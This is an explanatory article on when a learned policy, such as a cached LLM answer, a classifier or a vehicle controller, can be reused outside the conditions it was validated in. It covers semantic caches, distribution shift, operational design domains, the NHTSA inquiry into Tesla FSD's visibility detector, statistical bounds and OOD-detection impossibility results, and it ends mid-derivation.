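# Deciding when a learned policy can be reused outside the conditions it was validated in

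## What it means to validate a policy and to reuse it

A learned policy is a fixed rule, fitted to data, that maps an input to an action, an answer or a prediction. In this sense, policies include image classifiers, robot controllers, traffic-signal controllers and many parts of language-model systems. Engineers check a policy under some range of conditions before they rely on it, but eventually it receives an input from outside that range. A person or software must then decide whether to let the policy act on that input or have the system do something else.

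Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant built on a large language model (LLM) to buy 12 AAA batteries from Amazon. The model produces a plan (open the site, search for the batteries, press enter), and the system stores it to avoid calling the model next time. Another user then asks for a USB-C cable from Amazon. GPTCache, a popular open-source program for storing and reusing LLM answers, rates the two requests as similar enough and returns the plan for the batteries. This is the running example in *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues, 2025), which also tested GPTCache on 10,000 synthetic shopping requests. GPTCache reused a stored answer for 90.92% of them, and every reused answer was wrong.

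No request in that set repeated another, so any reuse was bound to be wrong, but the check did not detect this. GPTCache turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an input. It then compares embeddings by cosine similarity, a score that reaches 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The similarity threshold here was 0.95.

Results on real traffic are better, but bad matches are still common. *InstCache* (2024) ran GPTCache on English questions from WildChat, a log of conversations with ChatGPT, and used another language model, DeepSeek V3, to judge whether each matched pair of questions would have similar answers. One question about Alan Turing's views on consciousness matched a stored question about Hugh Everett's. At a threshold of 0.9, the cache returned a match for 22.00% of questions, and 29.86% of the matches were bad. At 0.95,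 it returned a match for 17.68%, and 33.55% were bad. The stricter threshold therefore removed matches for about 4.3% of all questions, and roughly 3.7 points of that were good matches, so it mostly prevented reuse that would have been fine. These figures depend on DeepSeek V3's judgments, which may have marked some good matches as bad.

### Stored answers and stored rules

The battery plan is a cached policy, which is a stored answer, plan or skill that a system reuses instead of working it out again. This plan gives the same output for every input, so whether the output is appropriate depends on which inputs the system uses it for.

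Chakraborty and colleagues built GenCache, which stores programs instead of answers. It groups similar past requests, has an LLM write a short program that reproduces their answers, and checks the program before storing it. For shopping requests, the program uses a text pattern to extract the item and inserts it into the search plan, so the same program works for batteries, cables and items no one has requested before. The program is a generalised policy, meaning one rule that covers many inputs. When only the item and the price varied, GenCache served 97.81% of requests from its store and got 1.97% of those wrong. When the wording also varied, it served 83.66% and got 7.84% wrong.

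A stored answer fails when the new question needs a different answer, and a stored program fails when the new sentence lacks the structure the program requires. Both cases call for a reuse test, meaning any check, made before or during use, that determines whether the stored answer or program can be used on an input nobody has checked. GPTCache uses an input-similarity test, which measures only how close the new input is to inputs already covered.

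### The four parts of a validated regime

A policy's validated regime is the set of conditions under which evidence shows that the policy meets a stated requirement. A description of the regime specifies a set or distribution of inputs, the performance requirement, the evidence, and the confidence that the evidence gives. Anyone designing a reuse test needs these details, and the statement that a policy "works" leaves most of them out.

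All four appear in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022). Inputs and their right answers come from a source distribution. A loss function scores each output, and the policy's risk is its average loss over the source. The operator states how much extra risk is tolerable. The evidence is a holdout sample of n labelled cases from the source. A concentration inequality turns the average loss on that sample into an upper limit on the true risk that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With Hoeffding's inequality, and losses of 0 for right and 1 for wrong, the limit is the observed error rate plus √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

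Suppose a policy errs on 30 of 1,000 holdout cases, an observed error rate of 3%. At 95% confidence the added margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the evidence supports an error rate below 6.9%. This bound therefore doesn't show that the policy meets a requirement of at most 5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, although Podkopaev and Ramdas point to tighter bounds for losses that vary little.

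Practice is often looser than this. By default, GenCache writes a program from as few as four examples and stores it if half of its outputs match on those same examples. The programs did far better than that in the experiment, but an operator could not have known this from the check alone.

The requirement also has to specify what counts as an error, because a policy can agree with the model and still be useless. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache modelled on vCache, which lets the operator cap the error rate. The cap applied to disagreement with the LLM, and between 62% and 92% of the reused answers were wrong because the LLM itself was wrong about that often.

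The error rate of reuse can be measured over all queries or only over those answered by reuse, and the two figures can differ widely. Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied when systems that look up documents before answering can safely reuse stored answers, whereas most earlier work focused on making reuse fast. In a test with verbatim repeats of earlier questions, a plain similarity cache gave wrong stored answers to about 15% of all queries. It answered only 41% of queries from the store, so 37% of its stored answers were wrong. A repeated question can still get a wrong answer, presumably because the answer was wrong when the cache stored it. The error rate is also uncertain when there are few reuses. Shah notes that zero wrong answers in nine reuses is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of about 34%.

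Sound evidence for a policy can also go out of date. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, express the requirement as an error budget, under which at most a share δ of queries may receive a wrong stored answer. One method they tested sets a similarity threshold that meets the budget on the first 10% of a stream of queries, then freezes it. When δ was 1% and the classes of query arrived one after another, the error rate ended at 11.4 to 12.5 times the budget.

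### How conditions change

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is drawn from a different distribution than the one used for training or validation, and in-distribution otherwise. Textbooks classify distribution shifts by which part of the relation between an input x and its correct answer y changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the right answer to each input, P(y | x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a more practical example, a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

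In label shift, the frequency of the answers, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common but still cause the same symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so that the same input now has a different right answer. The textbook's example is the word for a soft drink, which varies across the United States. Concept shift also affects controllers. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a traffic-signal controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. Heavier traffic brings unfamiliar counts, which is covariate shift. But the same counts may also be followed by different traffic over the next few minutes, and then the old choice of signal may no longer be right.

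Shah created this situation for caches by changing numbers in the source documents and asking the old questions again. Wrong answers rose from 37% to 56% of those served from the plain cache. Comparing questions could not have detected this increase, because the questions had not changed. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes the limiting case, in which every cat becomes a dog overnight but the images stay the same. No one could then tell from the inputs alone that anything had changed.

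Podkopaev and Ramdas doubt that operators need this way of sorting shifts. Real changes seldom fit a single category. During a flu season, for example, the prevalence of a disease changes, and mutations may also alter its symptoms. Many shifts are also harmless. In one of their illustrations, two classes form round clusters of points centred at −2 and +2 on the horizontal axis, each with a standard deviation of 1. The share of the right-hand class then falls from 70% to 30%, which is a large label shift. But a classifier that splits the plane at zero misclassifies about 2.3% of each class, so its error rate is the same whatever the mix.

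They call such a shift benign. A harmful shift is a change of conditions that makes the policy fail its requirement. In their formulation, this means that the risk under the new conditions exceeds the source risk by more than the stated tolerance. Harm therefore depends on the policy and the requirement as well as the data. The same change can be benign for one policy and harmful for another, or harmful only after somebody tightens the requirement.

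### Unusual, wrong, costly

People discussing reuse tend to conflate three questions: whether an input is unusual, whether the policy will fail on it, and how serious a failure would be.

The two clusters show how much the first two can differ. A point at +6 lies four standard deviations from the centre of its class, so almost any detector would flag it, yet it is among the safest points to classify because it is so far from the boundary. GenCache provides an example of the opposite case. It received the ordinary request "want a wireless headphone. need it in black", but one of its stored patterns matched the words after "need", so the program returned "it in black" as the item to buy.

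Many detectors measure whether the model is unsure, which is different from testing whether the input comes from another distribution, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

The harm from wrongly reusing an output depends on what that output triggers. Chakraborty and colleagues restricted GenCache to reversible actions, such as adding an item to a basket or querying a database. They connected it to an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud services, and in 3 of 298 incidents a reused answer led the agent to the wrong troubleshooting document. These errors had little effect because the researchers had switched off the agent's ability to apply repairs. The same 1% error rate would be more serious in an agent that could restart servers. Refusing reuse also adds delay, since a fresh call to the model took about 3.5 seconds,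 compared with 0.18 for a reused program.

### The errors a reuse test can make

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lays out the errors by distinguishing similarity, which is a relation between two questions, from validity, which is a relation between the stored answer and the new question. If the store holds "the Matterhorn" as the answer to which mountain is the tallest in the Alps, the same question asked again will match perfectly but get a wrong answer.

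Ideally, the test for each stored entry accepts exactly the inputs for which that entry is valid. A false acceptance occurs when the test accepts an input on which the policy fails, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects an input on which the policy would have succeeded.

A missed OOD input is an OOD input that a detector classifies as in-distribution, whether or not the policy fails on it. If a detector passes a cartoon cat and the classifier labels it "cat", the detector has missed an OOD input, but there has been no false acceptance. Accepting the headphone request is a false acceptance but not a missed OOD input, at least if the request counts as ordinary shopping traffic.

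When the test rejects an input, the policy abstains, meaning it gives no output. The fallback is what the system does next: recompute, use a simpler controller, stop, or ask a person. Shah's cache reuses an answer only if four checks pass, and generates a new one if any fails. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) calls this arrangement "fail closed" and defends it because refusing reuse only adds time, whereas a bad reuse presents wrong data as if it were correct. On 200 test queries, the cache made no false acceptances and 7 false rejections. Embedding similarity alone, at the same threshold, would have accepted all 146 queries that should have been refused.

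But stricter checks can remove most of the benefit of reuse. On Shah's verbatim repeats, the four checks cut wrong stored answers from about 15% of queries to none, but also cut reuse from 41% to 4%. Roughly a fifth of all queries had a correct stored answer that the stricter cache did not use. The fallback can also be wrong. In *Many Steps into One*, the fallback was the same LLM whose mistakes had filled the cache, so refusing reuse more often would have improved accuracy little.

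### Two scores for detectors

Research on OOD detection mostly reports two numbers. Both presuppose a detector that gives each input a score for how unusual it is.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. A coin flip gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. FPR@95 fixes a threshold that keeps 95% of in-distribution inputs and gives the share of OOD inputs that the detector then misses, so lower is better. (The letters stand for "false positive rate"; the convention here treats in-distribution as the positive class.)

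A detector can have a high AUROC and a poor FPR@95. Suppose in-distribution scores follow a bell curve centred at 0 and OOD scores follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.92. A threshold of 1.64 keeps 95% of the in-distribution inputs, but it also keeps 36% of the OOD inputs, so the FPR@95 is 36%.

AUROC and FPR@95 don't depend on how common OOD inputs are, so an operator has to supply that rate. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, this detector passes 36 of them and stops 495 of the 9,900 in-distribution inputs. Neither metric measures how many of those 36 the policy gets wrong.

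## Stating the validated regime and gathering the evidence for it

A reuse test compares a new input with a description of the validated regime, so engineers have to produce that description first. They list named conditions with limits, collect a sample that represents a reference distribution, or attach preconditions to a single stored item.

### Named conditions with limits

Makers of vehicles and aircraft write an operational design domain (ODD), a list of the conditions under which they intend a system to work. An ODD for a driver-assistance system might allow motorways, daylight, speeds up to 110 km/h and light rain. People can read such a list, and sensors can check many of its limits regardless of how the policy works.

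*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), calls for an operational domain for the whole system and a separate operational design domain (ODD) for the part that contains the learned model. Both support learning assurance, EASA's term for the planned work that gives adequate confidence that a learned component meets its requirements and copes with unseen data. At first, EASA will accept supervised learning only below the highest levels of safety criticality, because developers don't yet have agreed ways to show that they meet some of the harder objectives. In a discussion paper for national aviation directors, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain".

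According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, current EASA guidelines require developers to cover the operational design domain (ODD) completely and prove that it has no critical gaps. Werner and Christensen (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that developers get no further guidance on how to define an ODD, and propose a standard table for doing so. The road-vehicle practice of building ODDs from driving scenarios doesn't carry over directly to aviation, and Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, based theirs on data instead. The rules are still changing. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for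 trustworthy AI in aviation, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month public consultation from November 2025.

Even a carefully written operational design domain (ODD) leaves things out. It doesn't include how often each condition occurs, so it isn't enough on its own to estimate an error rate. It also omits any condition that nobody thought to name. Setting a separate limit for each condition implies that every combination within those limits is acceptable, but a policy that can handle rain and can handle 110 km/h may not handle both at once. Ten conditions with four levels each make more than a million combinations.

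### When nobody notices that the conditions have lapsed

An operational design domain (ODD) is of little use during operation unless a person or a sensor detects when conditions fall outside it. This problem is central to a US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that drives under a person's supervision. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver, who serves as the fallback. The software therefore tests whether the driving policy can be reused in the current conditions.

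The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By the time it closed that phase in March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne obscurants, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

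Tesla began work on an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has since advanced its investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents. The agency is concerned about the updated detector as well as the original.

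These are allegations, and none of the documents contains a finding that the detector is defective. The nine crashes also don't establish a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often the detector worked in poor visibility. The count may be too low, since Tesla told the agency that it could not identify crashes consistently because of gaps in its data and labels.

In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for much of what an outsider would need to judge the detector. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for monthly mileage with FSD engaged, the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the detector's training and test data, and its counts of correct and missed detections. Tesla also has to list the reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise. Another request covers the changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they altered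 the rate of missed detections. Making a detector less sensitive to avoid false rejections can easily increase false acceptances.

A driver who misses the warning can't act as a fallback. The agency asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked Tesla whether several public claims match what the system can do, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla's answers were due in August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing in October.

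### Samples and preconditions

A sample, such as the holdout cases of Podkopaev and Ramdas, describes a regime by example. Conditions appear in it roughly in proportion to how common they are, so it can be used to estimate an error rate. But that rate is an average, and it can be low even if the policy always fails in a rare condition. If 10 of 1,000 test images show fog and the policy fails on all 10, its error rate can still be 1%. A sample also doesn't state the regime's limits, so nobody can look up whether snow is included. A detector can only estimate how unusual a snowy image is compared with the images in the sample.

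A precondition is a statement attached to one stored item, such as an agent's skill, that must be true before the system reuses the item. For a cached answer, a sensible precondition is that the source document has not changed since the system stored the answer. That check would have caught the edited documents in Shah's experiment, but not the answers that were wrong from the start. Preconditions cover only the failures their author foresaw, and they don't provide an error rate.

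Operators can combine these descriptions by naming the conditions, then drawing a separate sample under each. They also need to know how many cases each sample must contain.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose an operator wants to claim that a policy errs on less than 1% of inputs, with 95% confidence. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, n independent trials would all succeed with probability 0.99ⁿ. The operator needs a run of successes so long that such a policy would produce it at most 5% of the time:

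0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 trials for the 1% claim. The operator has to choose the plan in advance, because someone who keeps adding trials until the result looks good has more than a 5% chance of making a false claim.

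The Clopper-Pearson bound, from 1934, extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. After E errors in n trials, with E less than n, the bound is the error rate u that solves

Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = γ, summed from i = 0 to E

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n and γ is the accepted chance of being wrong. The left side is the probability of seeing E errors or fewer. At any error rate above u, so few errors would be less likely than γ. With no errors the equation shrinks to (1 − u)ⁿ = γ, which is the calculation above.

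For the earlier example of 30 errors in 1,000 cases, Clopper-Pearson gives a limit of about 4.0% instead of Hoeffding's 6.9%, so the same data do support a requirement of at most 5%. Clopper-Pearson is tighter because it uses the exact distribution of right and wrong answers, whereas Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any loss between 0 and 1. For Shah's nine reuses without an error, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 28%. Shah's figure of about 34% matches the two-sided version, which allows a 2.5% chance of being wrong on each side.

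A policy that is good enough can still fail certification, because a small sample may happen to contain too many errors. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the chance of certification in advance and call it availability. They study systems that act only when a reliability score passes a threshold and otherwise abstain. In their main example, at most 10% of the served outputs may be wrong, the true error rate is 5%, and the operator accepts a 5% chance of issuing any false certificate. An 80% chance of certification then requires 179 served examples. In a sample of that size, the Clopper-Pearson bound stays below 10% if no more than 11 outputs are wrong, which happens about 81% of the time when the true error rate is 5%.

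Operators often want a separate certificate for each tool, content category or group of patients. Priye and colleagues keep the overall chance of a false certificate at 5% by dividing that 5% equally among the groups, so with fifty groups, each has to pass at the 0.1% level.

| Groups | True error rate | Served examples per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
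| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

The sample size needed per group grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups. The distance between the true error rate and the target has a much larger effect, because the sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of that distance. Shrinking the distance from five percentage points to one should multiply the sample size by about 25, and in the exact calculation it rises by a factor of 30.

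These figures assume that the examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and the certificate covers only traffic from that distribution. They also assume that the operator fixes the score, the groups and the order in which to try thresholds before drawing the sample. The calculation starts from the true error rate, which an operator can only guess when planning. The calculation counts only served examples, so a system that acts on one input in five has to receive five times as many inputs. The 80% applies to each group separately, so on average 40 of the fifty groups would get their certificate. If the groups are independent, the chance that all fifty do is about 1 in 70,000.

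An operator who can't collect that much data can merge groups, but merging hides differences between them. In simulations with known error rates, Priye and colleagues found that choosing well which groups to merge raised the certified share of traffic by 15.7 percentage points over just balancing the amount of data in each merged group. When they estimated the error rates from limited data, the gain fell to 0.5 points. Using one dataset to propose groupings and another to choose among them raised the gain to 6.0 points, though a random grouping with balanced data did nearly as well.

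### A controller tested outside its training conditions

Running more trials does not make up for testing in the wrong conditions. If a policy passed 299 trials on the same dry road, no one could tell from the result how it would behave on a wet one.

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tests G-Maneuver, a controller that performs J-turns. In a J-turn, a car reverses at speed, spins through 180° and drives away forwards, which could help it avoid a collision when braking is no longer enough. The controller produces a schedule of commands for five phases and the conditions for switching between them. Its developers refined it over 100 simulated attempts on dry asphalt from one starting state, and reported that 90.11% of turns ended within 10° of a full reversal.

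The new tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, and ran every combination of six settings once, for 1,152 trials:

- four kinds of weather, with road friction from 0.9 when clear to 0.6 in rain
- four waiting times, from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds, between placing the car in the scene and starting the manoeuvre
- four reverse speeds, from 6 to 18 m/s, at which the controller starts to steer
- three heading changes, from 75° to 105°, at which it starts to counter-steer
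- day or night, and three lengths of run after the manoeuvre, which should make no difference and did not

With the same 10° tolerance, 215 trials succeeded, or 18.7%. When the car was also required to have nearly stopped rotating and sliding by the time the controller handed back control, another 20 trials failed, leaving 195, or 16.9%. So the changed settings account for the drop from 90.11% to 18.7%, and the stricter requirement accounts for the further drop to 16.9%. Most failures were turns that stopped short.

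Starting conditions affected success more than any other physical setting. No trial succeeded when the manoeuvre began half a second after the car appeared in the scene, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Longer waits gave success rates between 17.0% and 27.1%. The simulator may be partly responsible for the early failures, since real cars don't drop onto the road just before a manoeuvre. Rain didn't reduce success overall, with a rate of 22.6% against 20.1% in clear weather. Success was only 4.9% in fog, but the car was already rolling when those trials began, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of fog from that of the car's motion.

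The headline comparison overstates how badly the original controller performs in new conditions, because the grid also changed the controller. Reverse speed and heading change are the policy's own switching thresholds, so changing them produces a different policy. Six of the twelve threshold combinations failed in all 96 of their trials. The best one succeeded in 54 of 96, all among the 72 trials with longer waits, for a 75% success rate in those trials. That rate is biased upward because it comes from picking the best combination after seeing the results, but it suggests that much of the fall came from the altered thresholds and the half-second start. The 16.9% also gives every combination equal weight, although they would not occur equally often on real roads.

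The results show why a list of separate limits can misdescribe a regime. At a reverse speed of 10 m/s, starting to counter-steer later helped the car complete its turn, but at 6 m/s it prevented the car from doing so. The acceptable range for one threshold therefore depends on the other. Chandra Shekar and colleagues also tried a search that picks its test points adaptively. Its 631 trials covered every level of every setting but missed two small regions where the controller sometimes worked. Missing a small safe region leads only to false rejections, but a search like this could also miss a small region of failures, which would lead to false acceptances.

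The results also depended on the definition of success. The simulator's built-in score accepted a final heading within 25° of a full reversal and kept measuring after the controller had handed back control. The threshold combination that scored highest on this measure, with 54.2% success, never completed a turn under the stricter test, because the controller handed back control too early and the car coasted the rest of the way.

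The simulator's accuracy limits all of this. A real car performed only two J-turns, in an open parking lot at about 6 m/s, conditions in which the simulator predicted that the turn could succeed. Both succeeded, with heading changes of 179.3° and 170.7°, but the forces did not match the simulation. Accepted simulated turns had an average peak sideways acceleration of 17.0 m/s², compared with 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² in the real ones, yet the simulated car rolled only about a tenth as much. A real car rolls more when sideways acceleration is higher, so at least one of the simulated figures must be wrong. The real car's lower speed explains some of the gap in acceleration, but the simulator also produced forces that no tyre could generate on asphalt. Its heading changes are therefore more trustworthy than its forces, and nobody has checked its predicted failures on a real car.

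Two successes in two trials are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 78%. The designers of an emergency manoeuvre presumably intend it for wet roads and higher speeds too, but a reuse test that allowed those conditions would let the policy act where nobody has measured how a real car behaves. Any operational design domain (ODD) written from intended use has the same problem. Engineers can use it to decide what to test, but the validated regime should include only the combinations of conditions they have tested and for which the results meet the requirement.

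## What a test on inputs alone can guarantee

Engineers can rarely get the right answers for new inputs before the policy has to act, so most reuse tests don't use them. These tests use the labelled cases from the validated regime, the new inputs, and what the policy computes from those inputs, such as its output and its confidence. No such test can guarantee that the policy will succeed on the new inputs without some assumption about the right answers for them.

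### Two worlds with the same inputs

Take a policy that has passed validation and a batch of new inputs, each with two possible answers.

1. In world A, the policy's output is right for every new input.
2. In world B, the new inputs are the same but each has the opposite right answer, so the policy is always wrong. The labelled cases from the validated regime are the same in both worlds.
3. A reuse test receives identical data in both worlds, so it accepts with the same probability, a, in both.
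4. Accepting in world B is a false acceptance, which happens with probability a. Rejecting in world A is a false rejection, which happens with probability 1 − a. The two probabilities add up to 1.

A test that falsely accepts the policy at most 1% of the time in world B must therefore falsely reject it at least 99% of the time in world A. A better embedding or a larger sample of inputs may change a, but the two error rates still sum to 1. The policy's confidence doesn't help either, because the policy computes it from the input.

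If the new inputs also occur in the validated regime, world B involves a concept shift, like Shah's edited documents. If they don't, those inputs may always have had the answers they have in world B, and nobody had checked them.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, used this construction to prove limits on learning. Their learner receives labelled examples from an old distribution and unlabelled examples from a new one, and has to produce a classifier for the new one. They examined three common assumptions:

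- covariate shift
- similar inputs, meaning that any region where two classifiers in the chosen class disagree contains nearly the same share of old and new inputs
- low joint error, meaning that at least one classifier in the class does well on both distributions

Covariate shift combined with either similar inputs or low joint error is not enough to guarantee accuracy on new inputs. For each pair of conditions, there are distributions on which, for every learner and every sample size, some assignment of correct answers makes the learner's classifier wrong on at least half of the new inputs with probability at least one half.

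A policy can fail on new inputs even when they are distributed almost identically to the validated ones. Suppose 1,000 evenly spaced points on a line are numbered in order. The odd points are the validated regime and all have the answer 0, while the even points are the new inputs and all have the answer 1. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each set, with a difference of at most 1 in 500. Covariate shift also holds, because no point is in both sets and so none has two different answers. Yet a policy that always outputs 0 is right on every validated point and wrong on every new one.

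Similar inputs and low joint error do suffice together, by a bound that Ben-David and others had published in 2006:

|error on new inputs − error on old inputs| ≤ λ + d

Here d measures how much the old and new input distributions differ, and λ is the joint error, the lowest sum of errors on the two distributions that any single classifier in the class achieves. An operator can estimate d from unlabelled inputs but needs labels for the new inputs to estimate λ.

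Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that estimating a policy's accuracy under new conditions is in general as hard as learning a new policy. An operator who knows the complete old distribution of inputs and answers, and the new distribution of inputs, can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift uniquely determine P(y | x) under the new conditions. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

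In the earlier two-cluster example, the classifier's error rate stays at 2.3% when the right-hand cluster's share falls from 70% to 30% under label shift. But the same new inputs could also come from covariate shift, in which a point at any given position keeps its old chance of belonging to each class. The error rate then rises to about 3.0%. If the error rate must be at most 2.5%, the policy passes under label shift but fails under covariate shift, even though the inputs are identical.

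A more modest detector would decide only whether an input is OOD. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when an algorithm can learn to do this from in-distribution examples alone. They call the task learnable if the detector's expected loss approaches the best possible for its class as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every allowed combination of in-distribution and OOD data. If all combinations are allowed, the task isn't learnable for any class of detectors worth considering.

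Overlap between the distributions is one reason. In the earlier example, the detector scores form bell curves centred at 0 for in-distribution inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. The cutoff with the fewest errors is 1.0 if half of all inputs are OOD, but 3.3 if only 1% are. An algorithm trained on in-distribution examples has no information about that share, so it can't choose the best cutoff for both cases.

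Ruling out overlap doesn't always help. Fang and colleagues proved that, for fully connected neural networks, the task is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but the number of possible 32-by-32 colour images has about 7,400 digits, so meeting it has little practical value. A more useful positive result applies when OOD inputs always keep some minimum distance from the in-distribution ones. If the input space is also closed and bounded, and the in-distribution classes are themselves learnable, a detector that measures distance to the nearest known examples succeeds as the sample grows.

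Later work was somewhat less pessimistic. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) adapts the theory to the metrics researchers commonly report, and again finds that some conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, where one sample size must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the sample size needed can vary by case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker definition, but an operator presumably can't tell in advance how much data will be enough. Even a perfect OOD detector would accept the inputs in world B if they came from the validated distribution.

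### Concept shift in an experiment

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) deliberately built something close to world B. Their policy was TabPFN, a neural network that takes a table of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Their detector, CALD, tests how easily the network can learn to contradict its own predictions on a new batch, using no labels from that batch.

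One experiment kept the inputs of the test batches and permuted the correct labels among the classes. Another changed how common each class was but not what its inputs looked like. The table gives CALD's AUROC for five of the ten datasets, including the awkward ones.

| Dataset | No shift | Class shares changed | Answers permuted | Change in accuracy when answers permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | −64.9 points |
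| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | −98.2 points |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | −82.7 points |
| UCI Heart | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | −52.2 points |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | −87.2 points |

On nine of the ten datasets, CALD failed to detect that the answers had been permuted. Its AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value, while accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. The exception was Covertype, where the researchers had sampled batches class by class. This slightly changed the inputs after the relabelling, and CALD detected that change. Changing the class shares barely affected accuracy, yet CALD detected it on seven datasets with an AUROC of at least 0.92.

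The experiment used a single model and two random seeds, but more runs would hardly change the outcome, because the design keeps the inputs identical and identical inputs must produce identical scores, apart from sampling noise. The experiment doesn't show how often real concept shifts leave the inputs unchanged. Many probably change them somewhat, as the earlier flu season would.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as an instance of a lemma in their paper, although the lemma is not itself an impossibility theorem. It splits up the change in a policy's error rate:

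change in error rate = average over old cases of (r − 1) × loss

A case is an input and its right answer, and r is how many times as common that case is under the new conditions as under the old ones. Cases the policy gets right have zero loss, so they add nothing to the formula. Two shifts of the same size can therefore have opposite effects, depending on whether they make the policy's mistakes more or less common. The formula applies only if every case that can occur under the new conditions could also have occurred under the old ones. Computing it requires the right answers, because r depends on them.

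CALD's one guarantee that requires no assumption about answers is a limit on false alarms. If a new batch comes from the same input distribution as 50 calibration batches, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 51. With the alarm set at the 5% level and every setting fixed in advance, the chance of a false alarm is at most 7%. This guarantee applies only to batches whose input distribution hasn't changed, and it doesn't limit false acceptances.

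### If the right answer changes smoothly

Guarantees about the policy's error become possible once we assume a limit on how the right answers vary with the input, for example, that they change little between nearby inputs.

Let x₀ be an input where engineers have measured the policy's error, and let x be a new input at distance D from it. Write π(x) for the policy's output and y(x) for the right answer, both of them numbers. By the triangle inequality,

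|π(x) − y(x)| ≤ |π(x) − π(x₀)| + |π(x₀) − y(x₀)| + |y(x₀) − y(x)|

Now assume that the policy's output changes by at most L_policy per unit of distance, and that the right answer changes by at most L_world. The first term on the right is then at most L_policy × D and the last is at most L_world × D, which gives

error at x ≤ error at x₀ + (L_policy + L_world) × D

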